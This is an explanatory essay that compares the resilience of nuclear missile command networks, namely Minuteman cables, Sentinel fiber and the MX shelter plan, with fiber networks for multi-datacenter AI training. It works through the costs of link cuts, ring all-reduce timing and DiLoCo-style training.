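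Keeping the existing plans would cost $13.9 billion over ten years. The first approach would add $2.4 billion, the second $1.8 billion, and both together $3.9 billion. Spending on the nuclear forces themselves could exceed $130 billion in just the first five years. Links and command posts were cheap compared with the weapons that depended on them, so cost alone does not easily explain their long neglect.

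In the last major round of upgrades, the Reagan administration modernized underground command posts and protected more equipment against EMP. The military also built the Ground Wave Emergency Network, a chain of low-frequency radio towers that relayed messages to one another, and developed Milstar, a satellite system that could resist jamming and nuclear effects. Hays concludes that by the end of the Cold War, even a well-executed first strike was less likely to eliminate the ability to retaliate.

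### How one circuit card silenced 50 missiles

Early on Saturday, October 23, 2010, the five control centers of a squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with all 50 of their missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based missile force. No cable had broken, and the power had not failed.

The five centers share the cables, and each checks the missiles' condition in its own time slot. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman's explanation that one center "didn't wait to take its turn." The spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the effect was like 50 people trying to talk at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. Crews could no longer verify the information they were receiving.

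According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, normal monitoring returned after about 46 minutes, once crews had isolated the faulty center and shut it down. They moved control of all 50 missiles to a single center, and all but one of the centers were soon back in the network. Guards meanwhile took several hours to go and check the 50 silos.

Investigators attributed the 2010 incident to a computer circuit card that someone had replaced but left an eighth of an inch short of fully seated, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. The same fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never adopted some of the resulting recommendations. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing one, which the investigators thought might have prevented the 2010 incident completely.

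This was a common-cause failure inside a network built for redundancy. Five control centers and many cable paths protect a squadron when a node stops transmitting or a cable breaks, but not when a node keeps transmitting at the wrong time, because all the centers use the same channel. Flooding probably made matters worse, since a network that repeats every signal along every path spreads a disruptive signal as thoroughly as a launch command.

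Officials said that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected" and that airborne launch control was available as a backup. John Noonan, a former Minuteman officer at the same base, told a panel that the loss of contact was "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says." Noonan had seen crews lose contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times in about 300 shifts.

The two positions partly concern different things, since crews can lose reliable status reports and still be able to launch. The crews also found a working configuration. But 46 minutes is longer than the flight of a Soviet or Russian land-based missile. If the fault had also blocked launch commands during an attack, launching the missiles would have depended on an aircraft, and 20 years earlier the Air Force had stopped keeping one in the air around the clock. The aircraft was still a much better backup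 than another control center on the same cables would have been.

### Replacing the cables and the aircraft

The old cables are still in use partly because replacing them would be expensive. Adkins put the total cable length at 32,443 miles for the three remaining Minuteman bases and the replacement cost at around $2 billion in 1999 dollars. Much of the route crosses private farms or protected wetlands. Engineers considered increasing the capacity of the existing copper, but its insulation limits the data rate, and some stretches run more than 40 miles between repeaters. Adding buried amplifiers with their own power supplies would create new points of failure.

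Optical fiber can run more than 100 miles without a repeater, and an EMP does not affect the signal in the glass. Adkins also listed the advantage that, with enough capacity, a squadron could manage with one control center instead of five. That would save money but concentrate control in fewer places, the weakness the airborne system had to cover.

The Sentinel, the Air Force's planned successor to Minuteman, would have fewer control centers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say* describes a plan for 24 launch centers and three command centers, one for each missile wing, joined by roughly 5,000 miles of fiber. Minuteman has 45 control centers for its 450 silos. Having fewer centers would not necessarily make the new system easier to disable if each could command many more missiles. That depends on how many separate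 paths the fiber provides, which can't be determined from its total length.

Construction of the fiber network has just begun. Kirkland (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM program’s utility corridor project commences with ‘golden shovel’ groundbreaking event*, reports that work started in western Nebraska on June 24 with a trial of more than 20 miles. Crews planned to compare drilling, plowing the cable in and digging open trenches, partly to see which damages farmland least. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the main cable-laying would start in 2027.

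Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, wants to reuse the existing strips of land as far as possible. This avoids many new negotiations with landowners. It also means a digging accident during the changeover could damage old copper and new fiber together.

The wider Sentinel program is late. A large cost increase in 2024 led the Pentagon to revoke its approval for full development. In February 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that officials expected a new decision by the end of the year. By December 5, the decision was near but had not yet come, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, noted in a February 2026 review that the Air Force still had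 to complete a master schedule and finish designing the launch facility.

Minuteman and its cables remain in service because of delays in replacing the missiles. The audit office said in its 2025 report that Air Force officials were studying whether they could operate the missiles through 2050. By then, the oldest cables would have been in the ground for almost 90 years.

The airborne backup is changing at the same time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Take Back on Looking Glass Mission for Nuclear C3*, 16 Navy E-6B aircraft have both carried the Looking Glass command post and relayed orders to submarines for 27 years. Sharing the aircraft saves money, but a technical fault that grounded the E-6B would affect both missions.

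The Navy is buying a separate aircraft, the E-130J, for the submarines alone. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Awards $3.5B Contract to Northrop Grumman to Develop Successor to E-6B* (2025) describes a contract for its mission equipment, including very-low-frequency radio. The Air Force therefore needs another way to send launch commands to its missiles from the air. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*, the Air Force planned to choose a purchasing strategy by September 2026. It could buy new aircraft or add the launch equipment to the E-4C, a large command aircraft already in development. The head of Global Strike Command discussed the second option in an interview for TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role*.

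The Air Force is also looking at another radio link for Sentinel, using digital high-frequency equipment that would resist jamming and work without satellites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Air Force explores digital high frequency for Sentinel, planned re-certification decision nears* (2026). High-frequency (shortwave) radio relies on the upper atmosphere to carry signals over long distances, so the link would be most useful if an enemy had disabled the satellites but had not disturbed the upper atmosphere.

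## MX: a fiber network for thousands of shelters

Accurate Soviet missiles threatened the Minuteman silos, so the Air Force wanted to hide its next missile, the MX. It planned to move 200 of them secretly among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying them all. President Carter chose this plan in 1979, but President Reagan dropped it in October 1981, before the shelters were built.

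The plan made communications harder because the Air Force had to command missiles scattered over an area about the size of Pennsylvania without revealing which shelters held them.

### A cable network for peacetime

GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, describes the network as planned one year into full-scale development. Optical fiber buried beside the roads would link the shelters, repair buildings, radar posts and security centers to two control centers. The same cables would carry launch commands, reports on each missile's condition, and messages for guards and maintenance crews. Relay points would retransmit messages throughout the network, as Minuteman's nodes did.

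Fiber was a young technology, and the signal needed a repeater every five or six miles to amplify it. A 100-mile run from a remote valley to a control center would have needed between 16 and 19 repeaters in a row. If each one worked 99.9 percent of the time and failures were independent, a run of 19 would have been down for about a week every year. The repeaters also needed electric power, and the Air Force had not decided how to supply it. Engineers hoped that better fiber would make repeaters unnecessary, but the contractor found the parts scarce and experimental. The fiber now being laid for Sentinel would have solved most of this problem.

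Nobody seems to have expected the cables to be much use after an attack. *Cable Data Network for the MX-Missile System* (Balicki, 1982), a paper from the contractor GTE, gives the network's purpose as "secure, reliable, pre-attack data communications." One reason for this limit is that MX had only two control centers for its 200 missiles, while Minuteman at its peak had 100 for 1,000. A few warheads could have destroyed both MX centers and left every surviving missile without a crew on the ground to command it.

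An attack on the shelters would also have badly damaged the cables. In one calculation, Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, assumed that the Soviet Union would aim 2,700 warheads at 4,600 shelters and that 85 percent of the warheads would each destroy one. About half the shelters and about 100 missiles would survive. Each missile carried ten warheads, so the United States would have roughly 1,000 left, about as many as it hoped to preserve.

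Now suppose that the cable simply ran from one shelter to the next along the road. If the attacker had picked its targets at random, a quarter of the surviving shelters would have lost the neighbors on both sides. A message that had to pass through ten shelters would have had about one chance in a thousand of getting through:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Baran's simulations suggest that a network with about three links per station could have stayed mostly connected after losses this heavy. Building one would have required laying many more cables across the desert, and the two control centers would still have been easy targets.

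### Keeping the traffic from giving the missiles away

The plan depended on the Soviet Union not knowing which shelters held missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, called keeping this secret "the equivalent of a new technology," according to Medalia. A missile gives off heat, sound, vibration, magnetism, and traces of chemicals and radiation, and it also produces communications. If any one of these signs revealed which shelters were occupied, the Soviet Union could aim at those 200 and ignore the other 4,400.

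Even an imperfect clue would help an attacker. If someone monitoring the network could correctly classify each shelter as occupied or empty 90 percent of the time, they would identify 180 of the 200 occupied shelters and mistake 440 empty ones for occupied. Attacking those 620 shelters with one fully reliable warhead each would destroy 90 percent of the missiles. Without the clue, destroying that many would take about 4,140 warheads.

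The plan was to encrypt all the traffic, but encryption hides only a message's contents. An eavesdropper can still see when a shelter transmits and how much. A real missile has a guidance system and a launcher whose condition changes, while the Air Force's decoys were 500,000-pound arches of steel and concrete with nothing to report. If only the shelters with missiles sent reports, an eavesdropper could find the missiles without breaking the code. The straightforward way to prevent this is for every shelter to send encrypted messages of the same length on the same schedule, with those without missiles sending dummy reports. That multiplies the traffic by 23, since only one shelter in 23 had a missile, but status reports are short and fiber has plenty of capacity.

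Maintenance could reveal which shelter held a missile. Even if the missile's fault report was encrypted, a repair vehicle driving straight to the shelter would give away the location. The Air Force planned for the transporter to stop at all 23 shelters in a cluster whenever it stopped at any of them, and to exchange a missile for a decoy, or pretend to, at each one.

Balicki reported that only four of the network designs considered met every requirement. The engineers compared the designs by how well they hid the missiles' locations and by cost, simplicity and performance, and used computer simulations of data flow to help choose between them. The need for concealment therefore influenced the network's layout, and encryption alone was not enough to hide the missiles.

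The public could also easily reach the cables, because the Air Force would fence off the shelters but leave the roads and surrounding land open. GAO noted that existing law might not allow guards to search people for sensors or confiscate the equipment. The Air Force considered asking for new laws or for control over the land within 150 feet of each shelter fence and of the center line of each cluster road. It did not want to stop mining companies from using sensing devices to look for minerals, and those devices would have made a spy's equipment harder to recognize.

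### Electromagnetic pulse, blackout and jamming

An EMP would not have disturbed the signals in the glass fiber, but the shelters were still exposed to it. The pulse begins when gamma rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. The earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and their motion produces a burst of radio energy that can reach the ground over a large part of a continent. Long metal wires act as antennas and collect the energy.

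The MX shelters needed electricity, and GAO warned that their buried power lines would pick up the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion and carry it into the shelters, where it would damage the electronics enough to disable the missiles. The Air Force was considering resistive wire, which would absorb some of the surge, but did not know whether the technology was good enough. Spacing the shelters a mile apart protected them from blast but not from the pulse, so a single explosion could in principle disable electronics in many shelters that no warhead had hit.

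The shift to digital equipment increased the danger. Hamre and colleagues explained that digital circuits work at very low voltages, so a sharp pulse can easily disrupt them or burn them out. The MX plan called for data processors at all 4,600 shelters, on all 200 launchers and at 100 to 300 radar sites. Hamre and colleagues reported that some experts expected equipment to fail everywhere at once, while others expected less widespread damage. Nobody could settle the disagreement by testing the entire system under realistic conditions.

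Blackout affects the path of a radio signal and can leave the equipment unharmed. Nuclear explosions fill parts of the upper atmosphere with free electrons, which absorb radio waves or bend them off course until the electrons recombine with the air. The effect depends on the frequency and on where the explosions occur. An attack elsewhere could therefore interrupt communications with the MX, so in March 1980 the Air Force proposed keeping the shelters at least 200 nautical miles from Minuteman silos, Strategic Air Command's headquarters and other likely targets. Heavy bombardment of those targets might otherwise disturb the atmosphere enough to cut off the aircraft commanding the MX from more senior commanders. According to GAO, this rule eliminated all the suitable land in Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska.

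A similar rule kept the shelters 200 nautical miles from coasts and international borders, partly to protect their communications from jamming. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer five times as far from a receiver as the friendly transmitter is needs 25 times the power to produce an equally strong signal. Distance therefore helps protect against a jammer on a ship or across a border, but not against one driven into the desert in a truck. The Soviet Union had years of practice jamming the Voice of America and had military units that specialized in electronic warfare.

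These rules and two others based on distance left only Nevada–Utah and Texas–New Mexico as possible sites, so the need for working radio links helped decide where the missiles could go.

Hamre and colleagues thought that a few well-coordinated acts of sabotage could also confuse commanders for tens of minutes, long enough for missiles to destroy bombers and command aircraft on the ground. But they pointed out that a clumsy attempt could give the United States extra warning. Satellites were not a completely safe alternative, because the Soviet Union had started testing anti-satellite weapons in the late 1960s and resumed after a pause.

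### Commanding the missiles from the air

After an attack, an airborne launch control center would have taken over. Airborne control was a backup for Minuteman, whose buried control centers might survive, but it was the main plan for the MX. The crew would send commands by medium-frequency radio, a band that includes AM broadcasts. The Department of Defense planned to bury an antenna at every shelter, and each launcher would have a radio to receive orders and send back reports. If a valid launch command arrived, the launcher would automatically push partway out of its shelter, raise the missile and fire it in about a minute.

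The Air Force had budgeted for seven C-130 aircraft, with one always in the air and another on the ground ready to take off. Buying more aircraft or a different type could have added over $100 million to the cost.

An attacker who destroyed both C-130s, one in the air and the other before takeoff, would have cut the main link to all the surviving missiles. GAO found that under this design, senior commanders would have no survivable two-way link to the launchers if the aircraft were unavailable. The Air Force was considering two remedies, a short-range system of limited capability for about $100 million and one with a longer range and a wider choice of frequencies for over $400 million. The second would cost only a little more than 1 percent of the $33.5 billion the Air Force expected to spend building and operating the MX until 2000.

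The link was also likely to fail before the missiles did. The missiles could stay dormant in their shelters on battery power, and the Department of Defense said that the power and communication systems were designed to last up to a year after an attack. That would be useful if the president wanted to hold some missiles back. But the C-130s, like the older command aircraft, could not have operated for long after a large attack. The Air Force also had doubts about whether manufacturers could produce enough of the special lithium batteries on time.

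Radio replies would also have weakened the missiles' disguise. If only real launchers answered, an enemy with suitable receivers might have been able to locate them for a second attack. Commanders would have had to weigh that risk against the value of knowing which missiles had survived.

### What a one-way order cannot do

A launch order can work without a reply, but GAO reported that commanders needed one to learn the state of the force and to confirm that missiles had received and carried out their orders.

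Suppose there are 1,000 targets and half of the 200 missiles survive, carrying 1,000 warheads between them. If the surviving missiles can report back, commanders can assign one warhead to each target.

If commanders can only transmit, they have to assign the targets before the attack, without knowing which missiles will be left. With 2,000 warheads, they can give each target two, on different missiles. If each missile has an even, independent chance of surviving, the result is:

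| Warheads left for a target | Chance | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 250 |
| One | 50% | 500 |
| Two | 25% | 250 |

The same 1,000 warheads survive, but a quarter of the targets are left uncovered. This ignores missiles that break down in flight. The missing reports reduce coverage as much as losing 25 of the 100 remaining missiles would.

A rule fixed in advance can recover some of the loss if the missiles can receive signals from each other. Suppose missile A has ten important targets and missile B has ten less important ones, and B's computer also stores A's list. If B receives no signal from A for a set time after the attack, it switches to A's targets. The important targets stay covered even though nobody at headquarters knows that A is gone. B can still wait for a valid order, so the rule doesn't have to give it authority to launch.

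This rule is weak because silence can have more than one cause. If A is intact but its radio has failed, both missiles will fire at A's targets and leave B's uncovered. A jammer that silenced the whole force could make many missiles switch targets unnecessarily. Minuteman's delay on a launch command from a single control center had a similar weakness, since a broken link could look the same as another crew's consent. Rules like these let a force keep working after a partition, but their designers have to decide beforehand what silence will mean, and that meaning will sometimes be wrong.

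### Whether shelters made command easier

The Department of Defense argued that, of all the ways to base the missiles, the shelters allowed "the highest level of reliable, survivable, and enduring control." It also warned that a command system less robust than its missile would become "the weak link which an enemy will seek to overcome."

The warning was sound, but the claim had little support. The department had rated 30 basing methods, including ships, airships and tunnels, against 11 criteria, none of which was communications. Only the MX in shelters received no negative marks. Two months later, GAO reported that the Air Force had not finished designing the cable network, chosen the aircraft, or found another survivable two-way link to the missiles.

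In peacetime, the shelters probably had an advantage. Buried fiber can carry far more data than a radio link to a submarine, and crews can check a missile at any time. Medalia listed very good command and control among the arguments for keeping missiles on land. But most of that advantage would disappear after an attack, when the MX would depend on aircraft and radio, as submarines and bombers did, and on some of the same senior commanders. Communications alone do not seem a strong reason to choose shelters over another basing method.

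The United States still uses several different kinds of links for its nuclear communications. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* describes wired links, with copper near the outer nodes and fiber where traffic comes together, and several kinds of radio running in parallel.

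## Synchronous training over dedicated fiber

Fiber between data centers that train one model synchronously has to work at every training step for months, whereas the MX cables had to work only until an attack began. Microsoft has built a network for this purpose and described it publicly, but with little detail about its routes. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example is hypothetical, but it includes enough numbers to calculate the effect of a broken link.

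### Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta

The first two sites in Fairwater, Microsoft's newest family of AI data centers, are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft article, describes a dedicated fiber network that connects them and will eventually reach others under construction. A manager quoted in the article says the sites run "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware." Microsoft expects linking the sites to cut some training jobs from several months to weeks, and eventually to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

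Microsoft put the second site so far from the first because spreading out made it easier to find land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, pointed out that one slow part holds up the whole training job, so Microsoft keeps AI traffic off its ordinary cloud network.

How much damage a cut would do depends on what crosses the link. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, Scott Guthrie, who runs the cloud business, describes a looser arrangement in which the company can assign different kinds of work to different sites. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a trade article written partly with AI, says that pre-training, the stage most sensitive to delay, typically stays at one site while later stages can move. If so, a cut would delay transfers between stages without stopping the main run.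 But the article gives no source for this, and Microsoft describes several sites cooperating on "nearly real-time model training."

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that it had connected the two sites, but the equipment in Wisconsin did not come online until April. Joint runs at full scale are therefore very unlikely to have started before the spring of 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced on June 23 that the first Wisconsin facility was fully operational and that a second, next door, would be finished in 2028. Microsoft did not name a model trained across both sites in that announcement or in the chief executive's prepared remarks on the July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, reported in October that village planners had backed Microsoft's new plan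 for the Wisconsin campus, which reduces the number of buildings but increases the total floor area to over 5.8 million square feet.

### What 120,000 fiber miles measures

Guthrie wrote that Microsoft had delivered "over 120,000 new fiber miles" across the United States in a year. Microsoft had bought some of this fiber years earlier and repurposed it for the AI network.

A fiber mile is one mile of a single glass strand, and a cable contains many strands:

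fiber miles = miles of cable × strands in the cable

Microsoft doesn't define "fiber miles," but it is almost certainly counting each strand separately, because 120,000 miles of separate routes would be more than twice the length of the interstate highway system. The industry-standard cable in Epoch AI's cost estimate has 288 strands, so 120,000 fiber miles would fill only about 417 miles of cable.

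The two Fairwater sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier. If all the new fiber ran between them, it would make about 171 strands. The same mileage could lie in one cable, where a single digger could cut every strand, or in ten cables along ten different roads, where the same accident would remove about a tenth of the capacity. Guthrie calls the network "high-resiliency," but neither of Microsoft's articles gives the number of separate routes.

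Guthrie says the Atlanta site has grid power with "4×9 availability," or 99.99 percent, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Microsoft therefore left out on-site generators and battery backup for the AI processors, which saved money and construction time. An operator that accepts occasional halts from power failures might also accept them from fiber cuts, if they were as short.

### How the sites combine their gradients

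Splitting each batch of examples among complete copies of the model is called data parallelism. If the sites differ in size, a bigger one takes more examples so that they all finish at about the same time. The average then has to give each site's gradient a weight equal to its share of the batch:

combined gradient = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_M g_M) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_M)

Here M is the number of sites, n₁ is the number of examples at the first site and g₁ is its average gradient.

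The simplest way to calculate this would be for every site to send its gradient to one hub, which would add them up and send back the result. With 23 sites, the hub would have to receive 22 full gradients at every step. Losing the hub would also stop the run, which is the weakness Baran objected to in centralized networks.

An all-reduce is a procedure that leaves every site with the combined result. In a ring all-reduce, each site exchanges data only with its two neighbors. Suppose five sites, A to E, stand in a ring. They cut their gradients into five matching pieces, each covering a fifth of the parameters. The first piece moves as follows:

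1. A sends its numbers for the piece to B, while E sends its own to D.
2. B adds its numbers to A's and passes the sum to C. D does the same with E's.
3. C adds both sums to its own numbers, which gives the total for all five sites, and sends that total to B and D.
4. B passes the total to A, and D passes it to E.

The other four pieces make the same journey at the same time, each shifted by one site, so that a different site completes each total. Every link is busy in both directions in every round. After four rounds, all five sites have the complete result, and each link has carried four-fifths of a gradient each way. In general:

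data on each link, each way = (M − 1)/M × size of the gradient

Adding sites therefore hardly increases the load on each link, and no site handles more traffic than the others. The weakness is that every exchange uses every link. In Baran's network, a message needed only one unbroken path, and most links could fail without affecting it.

### Epoch AI's 23-site design

In Epoch AI's example, 4,800 km of fiber would connect data centers beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States. The data centers would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

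The batch size determines how much time is available for each step. Bigger batches mean fewer steps and fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they improve the gradient very little. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI puts that limit at 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each step. The batch-size limit is one of the less certain numbers in the design, because the extrapolation goes far beyond any training run whose batch size is public.

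The time to exchange gradients has two parts. Each parameter needs 16 bits, so the gradient is:

72 trillion × 16 bits = 1,152 trillion bits, or about 1.15 petabits

Each link carries 6 petabits per second in each direction. Strictly, a link has to carry only 22/23 of the gradient, but Epoch AI rounds up to the whole of it:

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.192 seconds

The second part is the time light takes to travel. Each piece of the gradient goes halfway around the ring while the sites add it up, and halfway again as they pass the total back. That is one full circuit, at 5 microseconds per kilometer:

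4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds

The sum is 216 milliseconds, which Epoch AI gives as about 220. Switching equipment adds less than a millisecond over the whole ring, and resending damaged data adds about one millisecond. The exchange takes about 4.5 percent as long as the computing, just inside the 5 percent target. In practice it could add less time than this, because the machines can start sending gradients for some layers while still calculating others.

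Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, were more worried about distance. They calculated a round trip of 43 milliseconds between the US coasts and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. It would be if the sites had to exchange many small messages in sequence during each step. In Epoch AI's design, the delay occurs only once per step, and 43 milliseconds is less than 1 percent of 4.8 seconds, so capacity matters much more than distance. There is also some practical evidence, since NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

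The capacity is surprisingly cheap. Each strand pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so a link needs about 120 pairs, and these fit inside one 288-strand cable. The bill has three parts:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Digging and laying | $53,000 per km | About $255 million |
| Fiber and casing | $6,700 per km | About $32 million |
| Switches | About 240 at each site | About $120 million |

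Epoch AI puts the total cost of the fiber route at about $410 million. The data center buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion. Digging accounts for almost 90 percent of the route's cost, so it would be cheaper to lay a spare cable in the same trench, but that would add capacity without adding route diversity.

The estimate is probably too low because it omits the lasers and receivers at the ends of each link. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs 7,500 of these units at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. Assuming a price of $5,000 each, they would add about $1.7 billion. The network would then cost five times as much as Epoch AI calculated, but still less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings and servers.

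### Cutting the loop

A ring all-reduce can also run over sites cabled in a line, with traffic between the two ends passing back through all the others, so its use doesn't show that the cables form a ring. On a line, a single cut would partition the network.

Epoch AI's appendix describes the 4,800 km route as a ring, which can be checked against its list of power plants. A loop through all 23 plants is about 3,900 km in straight lines. The stated length is 23 percent longer, which leaves enough for the bends in real roads and the return to the starting point.

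After one cut, the loop becomes a line, and every site can still reach every other. But a signal between the two sites on either side of the cut must now travel through 4,600 km of fiber instead of about 200 km, which takes 23 milliseconds instead of one. How this delay affects training depends on the software.

If the all-reduce continues unchanged, ordinary rerouting sends the broken link's traffic the long way around. Every remaining link then carries about twice its previous load, so sending the data takes 384 milliseconds. Some pieces also make the detour twice, once on the way to being added up and once on the way back, which raises the travel time to about 68 milliseconds. The exchange now takes roughly 450 milliseconds in total.

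Better software would treat the sites as a line instead of a ring. The sites could pass their gradients from both ends toward the middle, adding as they go, and then send the totals back out. If they divide the gradient into many small pieces, the first totals can travel outward while later pieces are still coming in. Each link then carries one full gradient in each direction, only about 5 percent more than in the ring.

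| State of the network | Data on each link, each way | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loop | 1.1 petabits | About 220 ms |
| One cut, ordinary rerouting | 2.2 petabits | About 450 ms |
| One cut, sites regrouped as a line | 1.15 petabits | About 215 ms |
| Two cuts in different links | No path between the two groups | Cannot finish |

The line looks slightly faster only because of rounding in the first row. The closing link adds almost no speed and is useful mainly as a spare. Even with ordinary rerouting, the run would slow by only about 5 percent, or a little over an hour a day, provided the network finds the detour quickly. If that takes several seconds, as it can with standard routing software, the exchange may fail first and the whole job may have to restart.

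A damaged link that still works can slow training more than a severed one. Patel and colleagues describe a training run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which a few processors gradually slowed and held back the rest. The run's share of the hardware's theoretical speed fell from 40 percent to 30 percent until engineers removed the slow machines. Similarly, if one of the 23 links lost half its capacity, it would need 384 milliseconds to pass its data, and the other sites would have to wait. Shutting off that link and regrouping the sites as a line would bring the time back to about 215 milliseconds.

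After one link is cut, a second cut anywhere else splits the loop into two disconnected pieces. This is true of all 253 possible pairs of links. An outage at a site also removes the loop's redundancy if the site can no longer pass data along, because the other 22 sites then form a line that a single cut would break.

In Baran's terms, a loop of 23 sites and 23 links has a redundancy level of only one, below the 1.5 that Baran considered ample for ordinary equipment failures. Even so, closing the loop is worthwhile. Suppose each link is out of service 1 percent of the time, an invented figure, and failures are independent. A line of 22 links would be broken somewhere 20 percent of the time:

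1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20

The loop fails only if at least two of its 23 links are down at once:

1 − 0.99²³ − 23 × 0.01 × 0.99²² ≈ 0.022

That is about two days instead of 20 in a 100-day run. If two links share a trench near a site where they meet, one accident can cut both, and the advantage for those links disappears.

### What a stalled day costs

The buildings and servers in Epoch AI's design cost about $240 billion. If the owner writes them off over five years, each day of ownership costs:

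$240 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $130 million

Spread over four years, the equipment costs about $165 million a day. A complete stall uses up $5 million to $7 million of equipment life every hour, so two and a half to three days of it would cost as much as Epoch AI's entire network. The 5 percent slowdown after a single cut with ordinary rerouting would cost perhaps $6 million or $7 million a day.

Five years is too short a period to write off a building, however. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that roughly two-thirds of its latest quarterly capital spending went to short-lived assets, mostly processors. Servers make up a similar share, 62 percent, in Epoch AI's example. Writing off the buildings over 15 years and the servers over four or five lowers the daily cost to between $100 million and $120 million.

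These figures also leave out the value of other work the machines could do during a long repair, such as answering users' questions or generating synthetic data for later training. Epoch AI expects such tasks to take up much of the computing in a cluster of this size, and they are easier to divide among sites. On the other hand, the figures exclude staff, electricity and any revenue lost because the new model is late. For a company in a close race, the delay might matter more than the depreciation.

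### Restarting, or continuing with fewer sites

Every site has a complete copy of the model from the last finished step, so in principle a fiber cut loses only the few seconds of work in progress. But the sites have to agree on which step was the last one finished, because a cut in the middle of an exchange can leave some of them one update ahead of the others.

Training software often stops when an exchange fails, and the job restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and other numbers needed to resume training. Patel and colleagues point out that without special precautions, the failure of one processor among 100,000 can send all of them back to the last checkpoint. Developers therefore need frequent checkpoints even if their fiber never breaks.

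Saving takes time, so there is a best interval. If each save pauses training for C seconds, failures come every F seconds on average, and the interval between saves is T, then the share of time lost is roughly:

C/T + T/(2F)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work repeated after failures, which on average occur halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when T = √(2CF). With a 30-second pause and a failure every ten hours, both invented numbers, the best interval is about 24 minutes. A fiber cut would then destroy around 12 minutes of work on average, worth a little over $1 million in this example. Checkpoints limit this loss but don't shorten the wait for repairs, and a one-day wait would cost about a hundred times as much.

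Instead of waiting, the sites that can still reach one another can continue training. If they divide the full batch of 1.1 billion tokens among fewer machines, each step takes longer but produces the same kind of update as before. This mainly requires software that can drop the missing sites and reassign their examples without a lengthy restart.

The loss then depends on where the breaks fall. One cut on each side of the smallest site would isolate 307 megawatts of the 10-gigawatt total, and the other 22 sites could continue at about 97 percent of full speed. Cutting off the largest site would still leave 92 percent. The worst case is an even split, in which one half continues at half speed and the other sits idle or does other work. If the software required a response from all 23 sites, however, isolating any one of them would stop training completely.

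Someone has to decide which group of sites continues training. A simple rule is to choose the group with more than half the computing power, but this fails when the split is even, as it is between two sites of equal size. The MX planners faced a harder version of this problem, because a missile that stopped responding might have been destroyed or might only have lost its radio. Data center operators can usually phone each other, and losing the training fiber doesn't stop them from sending short messages over the ordinary internet, which is enough to settle which site continues.

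The internet is far too slow to replace the lost link for training, but the idle group can catch up quickly once crews repair the fiber. The link could carry all the current parameters in about 0.2 seconds, although loading them and the rest of the saved data into the machines would take longer.

If both groups keep training separately, they produce two different models, because they start from the same parameters but learn from different examples. Ordinary synchronous training has no step for merging the models, unlike DiLoCo and related methods.

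## Training that tolerates slow and broken links

In each round of DiLoCo, every site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites merge their copies. A site needs its links only for the merge, so it can keep training while a link is slow or briefly broken. Later versions, also from Google DeepMind, first shortened the wait at the end of each round and then removed it.

### How DiLoCo merges separate work

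Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described training as a repeated round:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Site m trains alone for H steps on its own part of the data and ends with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
3. The site subtracts its final parameters from its starting ones. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, uses the average to change the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

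With M sites, the two formulas are:

outer gradient of site m: Δₘ = θ − θₘ

average outer gradient: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ, which just averages the sites' parameters. This performed poorly in the experiments. Nesterov momentum, which also uses a running total v of the earlier rounds, worked best:

new v = 0.9 × v + Δ

new θ = θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new v)

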